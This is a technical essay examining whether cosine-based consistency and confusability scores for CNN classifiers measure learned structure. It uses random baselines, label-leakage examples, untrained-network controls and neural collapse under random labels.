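Confusability can also depend on the number of images per class. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) considers vectors that share a common offset plus random variation. Averaging reduces the variation but leaves the offset unchanged, so the cosine between two averages rises with the number of vectors in each. If the variation and the offset are equally large, two single vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.5, two averages of ten vectors reach 0.91, and two averages of a thousand reach 0.999. The effect is negligible between classes of 1,000 and 5,000 images, but confusability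 computed from ten images per class is not comparable with confusability computed from a full training set.

Dropping the lengths sometimes improves accuracy. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale*, studied classifiers that represent each class by a distribution of directions. They proved that when there are many dimensions, the length of a class's mean sets how strongly its score responds to an image's direction. They compared this classifier with one that uses only the cosine to each class mean. The cosine classifier was more accurate in 11 of 16 settings, mostly on datasets with 100 or more classes, and slightly less accurate in the other five, all on CIFAR-10. A measure can therefore work well for choosing between classes even if it omits how scattered each class is.

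### The nearest of many classes

Because confusability is a maximum, it also tends to rise with the number of classes. This happens even with random vectors. According to *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024), the cosine between two random vectors whose entries average zero is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a variance of one over the number of dimensions. For 64 channels, the standard deviation is 0.125. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) show in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that most angles between random vectors in many dimensions are close to 90 degrees, but the smallest angle in a large set can be well below that. They describe this smallest angle as a measure of the largest spurious correlation in the set.

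On average, the largest of nine draws from a normal distribution is 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 99 draws is 2.50 above it. So for a class whose mean points in a random direction among 64 channels, the expected confusability is 0.19 with nine other classes, 0.31 with 99, and about 0.39 with 999. More channels lower this baseline. With 512 channels and 199 other classes, it is 0.12.

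The ResNet's score of 0.109 on CIFAR-10 is below the random baseline of 0.19, so training seems to have placed the class patterns closer to perpendicular than chance would. This is a stronger result than falling below 0.5. Deng and colleagues also report a decision-pattern confusability of 0.548 for a ResNet on CIFAR-100. If this network also has 64 channels, the larger number of classes accounts for about 0.12 of the increase from 0.109, and the remaining 0.32 must have another cause.

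Similar classes are a likely cause of high confusability. CIFAR-100, for example, has separate classes for maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. Because confusability is a maximum, one close neighbour is enough to make it high. A class that is perpendicular to 98 others and has a cosine of 0.95 with one near-duplicate scores 0.95, although its average cosine with the other classes is below 0.01. If 100 classes consist of 50 such pairs, every class scores 0.95. A very different network, in which all 100 classes overlap with one another, could have the same average confusability.

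The random baseline is only a guide, because it assumes that all channels vary by similar amounts and that contributions are negative as often as positive. Real decision patterns have a few strong channels and many weak ones, which makes most cosines smaller and an occasional large one more likely.

### Positive entries, offsets and dominant channels

Activation patterns need a different baseline because ReLU leaves them without negative entries. Take a random vector with normally distributed entries and replace the negative ones with zero. The average entry is then $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.40, and the average squared entry is 1/2. For two unrelated vectors of this kind, the expected product of matching entries is $1/(2\pi)$, so their typical cosine is

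$$\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32$$

With 64 channels and nine other classes, the expected maximum is about 0.45. The ResNet's activation patterns on CIFAR-10 have a confusability of 0.542, which is not far above that. Much of the apparent gap between this score and the 0.109 for decision patterns may therefore come from the sign of the entries rather than from how the network uses its channels.

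In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) construct an even simpler case with non-negative values. Four ReLU units each have a different preferred direction on a circle. For two inputs a quarter-turn apart, the cosine between the responses can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending only on how far all four preferred directions are rotated together. The cosine changes even though a linear readout can recover the input perfectly at every rotation.

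A shared offset can affect decision patterns too. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every class's weight on one channel leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Take the earlier image with pooled averages (2, 3, 1), and add 10 to both weights on channel 2:

| | Cat pattern | Truck pattern | Cat logit minus truck logit | Cosine of the two patterns |
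|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (4, 3, 0) | (−2, 0, 3) | 6 | −0.44 |
| With 10 added on channel 2 | (4, 33, 0) | (−2, 30, 3) | 6 | 0.98 |

The classifier gives the same answers with the same confidence, but its two patterns go from nearly opposed to nearly identical. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, because in plain gradient descent the loss's updates to a channel's weights cancel out across the classes, so training doesn't build up a common offset. Still, the example shows that decision patterns depend on more than the classifier's behaviour.

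Offsets in language models are large and well documented. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, found that the average vector in GPT-2, an early language model, had entries from −32 to 198. The average cosine between random pairs of vectors largely reflects such an offset and reveals little about how the vectors spread around it.

A single channel can dominate the cosine even without a shared offset. Suppose one channel contributes 24 to the logit for every image of a class, while the other 63 contributions vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The dot product of two patterns is then about 24² = 576, and each pattern's squared length is about 576 + 63 = 639. The cosine is therefore about 0.90, even though 63 of the 64 channels vary independently between images. If each class has a different dominant channel, confusability is close to zero.

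The 63 channels also affect the answer, since their sum typically varies by about 8 from image to image, a third of the dominant channel's contribution. The logit simply adds the contributions, but the cosine multiplies them in pairs, which gives large entries extra weight.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an extreme version in four language models that represent each word by 768 numbers. In two layers of one model, XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words. Deleting one dimension from XLNet's final layer left similarities that explained less than 3% of the variation in the original ones.

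They then set dimensions to zero one at a time and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions. The class weights partly protect decision patterns from this mismatch, but activation patterns have no such protection.

### Same-class pairs in SigLIP

Trained networks can also show overlap between individual images even when the class averages are well separated. SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and its successor SigLIP2 had additional training on pictures alone. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, plotted the cosines between pairs of ImageNet pictures in both models. Many pairs from the same class were less similar than some pairs from different classes.

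Herzog and Wang disagree with earlier researchers, who treated this kind of overlap as a defect of training on captions. One reason is that SigLIP2 has the same overlap despite its additional training on pictures. They also argue that a general-purpose model should represent much more than the class label, such as a picture's style or background, so two cats in different settings can reasonably be further apart than a cat and a dog in the same setting.

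Class averages still work well in these models. Herzog and Wang classified pictures by their similarity to the mean of a few labelled examples from each class. Across 11 datasets, SigLIP's accuracy was 57.3% with one example per class and 82.5% with 16. The mean is useful for classification because averaging removes much of the variation within a class. Confusability is based on the same kind of mean, so it can be low even when a model has many overlapping pairs.

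SigLIP wasn't trained directly on ImageNet's class labels. A classifier trained on them is more likely to discard differences within a class, so the overlap in SigLIP doesn't imply a similar amount in the networks that Deng and colleagues tested.

### Remedies and their costs

The usual way to remove an offset is centring, which means subtracting the average of all patterns before calculating cosines. This removes the large common entry in the softmax example, but it can also fix the average cosine between classes, whatever the network has learned. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that if $K$ class means have equal length after centring, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes. Abrahao withdrew earlier claims of his that relied on this average. The maximum cosine still varies between networks, but a low average after centring is not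 evidence that the classes are separated.

Centring makes the confusability of class A a worse guide to the hidden minority. When A and B are the same size, all the centred patterns lie on one line, with the A majority at one end and the A minority and B at the other. The consistency of A falls from 0.905 to 0.81, which is a useful warning. But the cosine between the class means falls to −1, the best possible value, because the centred means of two equal-sized classes always point in opposite directions.

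For dominant channels, Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. Standardising made cosines in the language models agree better with human judgements of word similarity. In a classifier, though, it would give a channel that hardly affects the answer as much influence on the cosine as one that decides the answer.

Another option is to remove the dominant directions. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models that turn text into vectors. In models where a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative measure beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with human labels. In the other models, the average gap was 0.001. Removing the leading directions restored most of cosine's performance but, as Parupudi acknowledges, also removed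 whatever else those directions contained. In a decision pattern, this would remove the main evidence for the class. The 1% threshold also doesn't transfer to 64 channels, because each channel would hold 1.6% of the variance even if the variance were spread evenly.

Herzog and Wang tried a more selective approach, keeping only the directions in which captions for different class names vary most. This made every model they tested better, on average, at finding pictures of the same class. But it made CLIP, an older model of the same kind as SigLIP, worse at finding driving scenes with the same weather or time of day. This could be a serious problem for anyone looking for hidden subgroups, because the background that such a projection discards may be what distinguishes a subgroup.

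A simpler step is to publish the full distribution of pairwise cosines instead of its average. The earlier table shows that the three classes with consistency near 0.90 have very different distributions. A class of 5,000 images has about 12.5 million pairs, which a computer can easily handle. However, a histogram doesn't identify the unusual images, and a very small minority is easy to miss because a minority of 1% appears in only about 2% of the pairs.

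Nearest-neighbour checks identify individual images in the minority, but only if the minority lies near another class. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 images, and 5% of A's images have the same pattern as B's. Each image in that minority shares its exact pattern with 49 others from A and 1,000 from B, so about 95% of its closest neighbours belong to the wrong class. If the 5% instead pointed in a direction that no other class used, their nearest neighbours would all come from A, and the check would miss them.

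Clustering the images within a class can find such isolated groups. Splitting the two equal groups 37 degrees apart raises consistency from 0.90 for the whole class to 1 within each part. Splitting a large, round cloud in 64 dimensions raises it only to about 0.901. But real classes are rarely so round. If the images form a continuous arc with most near the middle, cutting the arc in half raises consistency from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the class has no separate groups.

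A clustering program returns groups whether or not the data contain any, so its results need a baseline. Abrahao used random clouds with no groups but the same overall shape as the data from language models. Clustering the real data had appeared to give separations hundreds of times larger than assigning groups at random. Clustering the random clouds gave most of the same separation, and the separation in the real data was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large. This baseline is deliberately strict. Real groups also help determine the overall shape, so matching that shape can lead to some real structure being ruled out along with the false.

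## Two classes with identical activations

Decision patterns score better than activation patterns in almost every comparison that Deng and colleagues report. They attribute this to decision patterns holding the evidence for one class, whereas activations are features with no class attached. But the scores may also be better because calculating a decision pattern requires the image's correct label. The label determines which class's output weights multiply the activations, and those weights can separate two classes that the network's features don't separate at all.

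### The pattern as a product

In a ResNet, as derived earlier, the gradient weight is the output weight $W_{ck}$ divided by $Z$, whatever the image. The decision pattern is therefore the activation pattern multiplied, channel by channel, by the output weights of the class:

$$p^c(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\big(W_{c1}F_1(x),\ \ldots,\ W_{cK}F_K(x)\big)$$

The dot product of two patterns depends on whether the images $x$ and $y$ belong to the same class $c$ or to different classes $c$ and $d$:

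$$p^c(x)\cdot p^c(y) = \frac{1}{Z^2}\sum_k W_{ck}^2\,F_k(x)F_k(y)$$

$$p^c(x)\cdot p^d(y) = \frac{1}{Z^2}\sum_k W_{ck}W_{dk}\,F_k(x)F_k(y)$$

Within a class, the weights are squared, so no term is negative. Between classes, a term is negative when the two classes' weights for a channel have opposite signs and both images activate that channel. Confusability therefore partly measures how similar the two classes' rows of output weights are, and these weights don't depend on the input images.

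None of this holds exactly for the original VGG-16, which has extra layers and no average pooling. Without pooling, each position in a map has its own weight. If a map has only two positions, with weights of 1 and −1 for "cat", a response of (4, 0) adds 4 to the cat logit and a response of (0, 4) subtracts 4. But the average weight is 0, so the channel's entry in the decision pattern is 0 in both cases. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found this flaw in Grad-CAM's heat maps. They fix it by multiplying gradient and response at each position before summing, which would also work for decision patterns.

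The ReLU steps between VGG-16's last layers also make the gradient depend on the image. Suppose a cat logit equals the absolute difference between two channels, which two ReLU units can compute. Images with activations (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) have an activation similarity of 0.995. Their gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so their decision patterns are (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1), with a similarity of −0.995. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the gradient weight as a "partial linearization" of the later layers, a straight-line approximation that is good only near the given image.

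### Perpendicular patterns from the same features

Now take a network with four channels, average pooling and one linear layer. Every image of class A and every image of class B has the same activations. Leaving out the constant $Z$:

| Images | Activation pattern | Weights of own class | Decision pattern | Logit for A | Logit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
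| Class B | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The two classes' activation patterns have a similarity of 1. Their decision patterns have a similarity of 0, and each class has a consistency of 1. The last two scores are ideal, yet the network gives both classes the same logit for every image and can only guess. The decision patterns differ only because of the labels, which the person calculating the scores supplied.

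An accurate classifier can't have identical activations for two classes, but the differences can be small. Suppose class A images have activations (1.1, 1, 1.1, 1) and class B images have (1, 1.1, 1, 1.1). The correct logit is now always 2.2 and the other is 2, so the network classifies every image correctly. The activation similarity is still 0.995. The decision patterns are still perpendicular, so confusability is 0, the same as for a network that guesses.

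In the guessing network, taking gradients of the probabilities instead of the logits makes the two classes look even further apart. The patterns become proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1) for class A and (−1, 1, −1, 1) for class B, and the similarity falls from 0 to −1. Probability gradients do avoid an ambiguity of logit gradients, which can change while the probabilities stay the same, as in the earlier example of a shared offset. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) both make this point about logit gradients.

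### Explanations that leak the label

Methods that highlight the important parts of an input have the same problem. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call a method, such as Grad-CAM, class-dependent if its result depends on which class the user asks about. They prove that when the user asks about the correct class, the highlighted features alone can predict the label better than the complete input does. This is because the method gives low scores to features that count against the chosen class, and so leaves them out.

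One of their examples is a hospital note recording that a patient "denies chest pain". A model might predict a 55% chance of readmission from the full note and an 80% chance without the word "denies". They tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. On all three datasets, many of the methods selected top features that gave better predictions than the full set. Errors in the scoring model could explain some of this improvement. Two methods designed not to depend on a class showed a much smaller improvement, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

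These experiments removed parts of inputs and didn't examine channel patterns, but the guessing network leaks the label in the same sense. Given only its activations, both labels are equally likely, but anyone who sees the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) knows that the label was A.

### What an untrained network should score

If output weights can separate classes on their own, confusability may be low even without training. Before training, programs usually draw each output weight at random, with positive and negative values equally likely. Reversing the sign of one weight reverses the sign of the matching entry in every pattern of that class, without changing any lengths. The cosine between two class means is therefore as likely to be negative as positive, whatever the features are, and its average over random weights is zero.

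The highest of several such cosines is above zero. If all 64 channels respond equally, the expected maximum over nine other classes is 0.19, the random baseline. Uneven responses raise it, because fewer channels then account for most of the pattern. If the responses are as uneven as the sizes of random draws from a normal distribution, the variance of the cosine triples and the expected maximum is about 0.32. Both values are below the 0.5 that Deng and colleagues treat as low. With 100 classes, the same calculation gives 0.31 for equal responses and 0.54 for uneven ones. Their trained ResNet scores 0.548 on CIFAR-100, so if it too has 64 channels, its score is no better than random weights should produce.

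High consistency is less certain, since it requires an untrained network to respond to different images in much the same way. For a wide, fully connected layer (one in which every output is a weighted sum of all inputs) with random weights and ReLU, there is an exact formula for the average effect on a cosine $\rho$. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, give it as

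$$\rho_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}$$

Two perpendicular inputs have a similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) shows that layers of limited width bring inputs together even faster. Under the formula above, the angle shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the depth, but random fluctuations in each layer add an exponential decay. The paper's predictions closely matched simulations of 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer.

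Convolutional layers behave differently on photographs. Nachum and colleagues passed pairs of images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of clothing pictures through one random convolutional layer, and the similarities hardly changed. They attribute this to the large, nearly uniform patches in natural images, where a small filter covers the same values almost everywhere. There was still a slight contraction, which builds up with depth and is stronger after common preparation steps such as subtracting the mean.

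The most direct measurement comes from *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which compared a ResNet's activations just before the output layer for 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The average cosine similarity over all pairs of photographs was 0.56 in a ResNet trained on ImageNet and 0.99 in a randomly initialised one. Random noise in place of photographs also produced activations within a narrow range of directions.

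Putting these results together gives a prediction for an untrained ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Score | Trained, reported | Untrained, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, activation | 0.894 | about 0.99 |
| Consistency, decision | 0.973 | about 0.99 |
| Confusability, activation | 0.542 | close to 1 |
| Confusability, decision | 0.109 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Deng and colleagues report no untrained control, so the right-hand column remains a prediction. If it is correct, a network that has learned nothing would meet both of their thresholds. Its activation confusability, the one score of the two that doesn't use the label, would show that it had learned nothing.

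Batch normalisation could make the prediction for consistency wrong. This step, standard in ResNets, rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a group of images. Nachum and colleagues found that it prevents the collapse, and that inputs instead move towards perpendicular in the deeper layers. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) has a similar result for fully connected layers. Yet the ResNet that Liang and colleagues tested includes batch normalisation and still reached 0.99, possibly because a new network usually starts with a stored mean of 0 and spread of 1, and using those values instead of the images' own statistics amounts to no normalisation. The control is worth running with both sets of statistics. The argument for low confusability holds in either case.

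### Similarity inherited from the images

Untrained networks can also look alike because they receive the same pictures. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this for a popular method of comparing two networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. The method lists how similar every pair of images is inside each network, then measures how well the two lists agree.

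Two copies of a trained ResNet, each scrambled by adding different random noise to all its weights, had an agreement of 0.99 when their first layers were compared on 20 CIFAR-10 images. A trained ResNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 agreed less, at 0.95, although they should have much more in common. Images with similar pixels stay similar after almost any first layer, so the similarities between images in each layer's output largely reproduce those between the images themselves.

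Cui and colleagues made the correction by regression. They calculated how similar each pair of images is in raw pixels, found the multiple of these values that best fits each network's list, subtracted that multiple from the list, and compared what remained. Agreement between the scrambled networks fell to 0.43, while agreement between the related pair was still 0.72.

Similar pictures can raise intra-class consistency in the same way. Many photographs of ships include blue water, and even random filters turn similar colours into similar channel averages. Subtracting pixel similarity probably won't correct for this in the last layer. When Cui and colleagues tried to tell 50 pairs of trained networks from random ones, the corrected measure identified every pair in each of the first four blocks of layers and almost none after that. They suggest that the input's effect may no longer be simply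 additive in deep layers. An untrained network with the same design is a more practical baseline, because it passes the pictures through the same number of layers.

### What the class weights are for

Deng and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. A decision pattern is meant to describe the evidence for a given class, so its dependence on the class is deliberate. Suppose three channels respond to ears, fur and sofas, and two cat pictures produce activations (2, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 0). The similarity of the activations is 0.69, but if the cat weights are (1, 1, 0), both decision patterns are (2, 2, 0) and their similarity is 1. That is correct if the question is whether the network supports "cat" in the same way in both pictures, since the sofa matters only if it supports some other class.

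Jethani and colleagues also defend class-dependent methods for some purposes. For example, someone looking for the parts of a molecule that stop a bacterium from growing wants to know what supports that one outcome. The chosen class is then the same for every item, which avoids the leak they describe, because that leak comes from choosing the class separately for each item.

Intra-class consistency meets this condition because all the images of a class share one set of weights. Its rise from 0.894 to 0.973 in the CIFAR-10 ResNet is therefore better evidence than the fall in confusability. Random weights would leave consistency at about 0.89 on average, because they would tend to be no larger for stable channels than for unstable ones. The rise suggests that much of the variation among images of a class is in channels with small weights for that class.

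There is a duller possibility, though. The class weights might simply make one channel dominant, which raises consistency however much the other channels vary.

### Controls

A simple control for the label is to use one class's weights for all images. To find out how easily dogs pass for cats, calculate the cat pattern of every dog and compare the average with that of the cats. Another option is to use the class that the network predicted. A third is to join the patterns for all classes into one long list, which needs no label. In the two small networks above, the similarity between classes A and B depends heavily on this choice:

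| Weights used for each image | Network that guesses | Network that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0 | 0 |
| Class A for all images | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 0 |
| All classes joined | 1 | 0.995 |

Only the predicted class gives clearly different values for the two networks. But it adds little on training images, where a good classifier's predictions are nearly always the correct labels. Jethani and colleagues prove that explanations for the predicted class can't leak the correct label on average, but can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Using class A throughout has the opposite weakness, since it makes the two classes look identical even when the network distinguishes them. This happens because their patterns differ only in length, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

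Shuffling each class's output weights across channels keeps their sizes and signs but breaks their match with the features. If consistency stays at 0.97, the high value comes from a few large weights and not from the network relying on stable channels. Shuffling each class separately also shows how low confusability gets by chance. Applying the same shuffle to all classes preserves the similarities between their weights, so it isolates the effect of the match with the features.

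What is shuffled determines how hard the test is to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve equations, rejects a test that shuffles a concept's values across points in space, because shuffling destroys smoothness and so every smooth concept passes. Shuffling the labels among images would be a similarly weak test here, since any network that preserves some similarity between pictures of ships would pass.

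*PhysSAE* instead compares each trained network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. A result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such tests throughout the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had already reported such a failure in language models.

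Grad-CAM has already passed one test with randomised weights. Draelos and Carin recount that earlier researchers scrambled the network and found that Grad-CAM's heat maps no longer looked convincing. That doesn't answer the present question, because scrambling can change every individual pattern and still leave the patterns consistent within classes and nearly perpendicular between them.

Randomising only part of the network would be more informative, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes partial resets among its suggested comparisons. If only the output layer were randomised and the trained features were kept, the CIFAR-10 ResNet should have a consistency of about 0.89 and a confusability of 0.2 to 0.3. The reported scores of 0.973 and 0.109 are both better, so the trained output weights probably contribute to them. The experiment requires only 640 new random weights and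 another pass over the images, with no further training.

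## Networks trained on random labels

An untrained network can probably get good scores from its random output weights. A thoroughly trained network can also get good scores, even if its labels were assigned at random, because of neural collapse, a regular pattern that appears late in training.

### How features collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven standard datasets. They continued training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and tracked the features just before the output layer.

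Features of images with the same label moved together until they almost coincided at their class mean. The class means ended up at the same distance from their overall average, with the same angle between every pair. Each class's output weights came to point in the direction from the overall average to that class's mean. In the end, the network in effect chose the class with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Subtract the overall average from the $C$ class means, and call the results $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_C$. They add up to zero. If they all have length $L$ and every pair has the same cosine $q$, then

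$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_c \mu_c \Big\rVert^2 = C L^2 + C(C-1)L^2 q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The average cosine between centred class means of equal length is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for 100, whether or not the network has collapsed. In a collapsed network every pair of means has this cosine, so the highest cosine is as low as it can be.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explain why training leads to collapse. Their model ignores the earlier layers and optimizes each image's features directly, with a penalty on large features and large weights. They prove that the best solutions are all collapsed and that training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum, because at every other point where the gradient is zero, some direction still lowers the loss.

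The first part of the collapse has a short proof. For fixed output weights, the loss at the average of several feature vectors is never higher than the average of their losses, and the penalty on the average vector is lower than the average of their penalties unless the vectors are identical. Replacing all the features of a class by their mean therefore lowers the sum of loss and penalty unless they are already identical, so at the best solution each class is a single point. The proof assumes only that the earlier layers are flexible enough to send any picture to any point, so it holds whatever the pictures are.

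### Collapse in terms of the two scores

If all images of a class have the same activations, their intra-class consistency is 1. In a network that pools and then applies one linear layer, their decision patterns are identical too. For partly collapsed features of similar length, the formula for the length of the mean gives

$$S_{\text{intra}} \approx \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

where $r$ is the typical distance of an image from its class mean, divided by the length of that mean.

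Confusability is more complicated because the 2026 study does not centre its patterns, and after ReLU the cosine between two uncentred activation means cannot fall below 0. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that this cosine reaches 0 in a two-layer ReLU network that starts with very small weights and learns in infinitely small steps. If the means are perpendicular and equal in length, subtracting their overall average gives the evenly spaced arrangement with cosine $-1/(C-1)$.

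Their theorem requires easy data, in which the cosine between two inputs is positive if they share a label and negative if they don't. Raw pixel values are never negative, so photographs can't meet this condition without preprocessing. The features in the theorem gather along a line rather than at a point, so their consistency is 1 even though their lengths can differ.

Two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no channel is active in both. A deeper network can collapse without separating its channels this completely. The three constructed networks below have four classes each and are perfectly collapsed, with output weights that match the centred means and suitable biases.

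| Activations of the four classes | Consistency | Confusability, centred activation | Confusability, activation | Confusability, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0), (0,0,0,1) | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus a fifth channel that is always 1 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | 1 | −0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the second network, the shared channel raises the activation score but has zero output weight, so it doesn't appear in the decision patterns. In the third, the first class shares a channel with each of the other classes, and each of those channels supports both classes that share it. Collapse therefore guarantees high consistency but not low confusability as Deng and colleagues calculate it.

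### Random labels on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pictures matter so little by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, a much more drastic change than the partial label noise in the 2026 study. They then trained ResNet18s and four-layer multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of several widths on the relabeled data. MLPs have no filters and connect every unit to all the outputs of the previous layer.

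Wider networks made fewer training errors, and their features collapsed more strongly. Once a network was wide enough, it reached zero training error, and its features collapsed just as they do with correct labels.

Each random class contains about 5,000 training images, of which roughly 500 are cats, 500 are trucks, and so on, so nothing visual distinguishes one class from another. Yet the images of a class end up with nearly the same features, so their consistency must be close to 1. Zhu and colleagues did not calculate either score. The confusability of centred activations should be close to −0.11, but without centring, confusability depends on how the classes share channels.

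Near-perfect consistency on training images is not evidence that the images share anything except their label. In a sense the score is still correct, since the output layer does treat all these images alike. But the earlier layers brought a particular cat and a particular truck to the same point in different ways, and neither score measures those layers.

There is some evidence that the earlier layers differ between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares such networks, including an MLP and a VGG. The inner layers had low rank with true labels, meaning that they used few independent directions, and much higher rank with random labels. Neighbouring layers became aligned with each other in both cases, but with random labels this alignment vanished as training continued.

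Networks also take longer to learn random labels than true ones. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) measured how many passes through its CIFAR-10 training images a convolutional network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. According to the curves they fitted, the full training set takes about 12 passes with true labels and 36 with random ones. With random labels, the network needed fewer passes when there were more images to memorise. Attri and Guth don't know why, but it shows that the network wasn't simply storing each image separately.

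### The same networks on new images

Attri and Guth also tested memorising networks on images they hadn't seen. They trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from a different starting point. The networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, the predictions became more confident during training but disagreed more with one another, and accuracy stayed near chance. Across starting points, a given test image was equally likely to be assigned any of the ten labels.

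This suggests that calculating the scores on new images is an easy way to expose a memorised class. The simplest case is a collapsed network with ten classes and one channel per class. Suppose that new images are labelled at random, in the same way as the training images, and that the network sends each new image to one of its ten points at random.

| Score | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
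| Consistency, activation and decision | 1 | 0.1 |
| Confusability, activation | 0 | 1 |
| Confusability, decision | 0 | 0.6 |

On new images, two members of a class land on the same point only one time in ten, and all the classes have the same average activation. Decision patterns give a lower similarity between classes, 0.6, only because the calculation uses the weights of each image's assigned label, so activation patterns are the better check here. Real networks also spread new images between the points, so their scores would be less extreme.

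Deng and colleagues made a check of this general kind when they measured how far test images shifted from the training means. A network that had memorised random labels would show large shifts on test images. Their correlations between shift and error are therefore safer to rely on than the two scores alone, at least if those scores come from training images.

### What collapse says about accuracy

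Equally collapsed networks can also differ in accuracy when the labels are correct. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with three training algorithms (SGD, Adam and L-BFGS). All three led to collapse, but test accuracy differed notably. The researchers point out that many networks can produce the same collapsed features on the training images yet process new images differently.

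A network can also do well on new images without neural collapse. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) added a term to the training objective that kept the features of each class from clustering. On CIFAR-10, these networks did as well on new images as ordinary networks did.

They also studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. In a small network learning arithmetic with remainders, the classes started to tighten during memorisation, before accuracy on new examples improved. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, found that the two changes happened closer together. In their MLP trained on MNIST, the spread of the training features fell as test accuracy rose, and both happened sooner with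 a stronger penalty on large weights.

The tasks and measures of spread differed, which may explain the disagreement. In any case, timing is weaker evidence than an experiment in which preventing collapse leaves accuracy unchanged.

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that if the classes are well separated in the data, training produces both approximate collapse and a small test error. Randomly labelled data does not meet this condition, because every class contains the same kinds of picture.

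### Incomplete collapse

The random-label experiment shows that high consistency can't rule out memorisation. It doesn't show that the networks in the 2026 study had memorised anything, and those networks probably hadn't collapsed completely.

On large datasets, features often stay spread out. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report that the ratio $r$ averages about 0.33 on ImageNet, compared with 0.00075 on MNIST. They attribute the difference partly to the task's difficulty. Ordinary training also works against collapse because it stops early and randomly alters the images, for example by cropping them.

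Under the approximation above, a ratio of 0.33 means a consistency of about 0.90, so a class can score above 0.9 even when its features have clearly not collapsed. The ResNet that Deng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has an activation consistency of 0.894, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.34. Networks trained on random labels should have a consistency much closer to 1 on their training images, provided the networks are wide enough to memorise those images.

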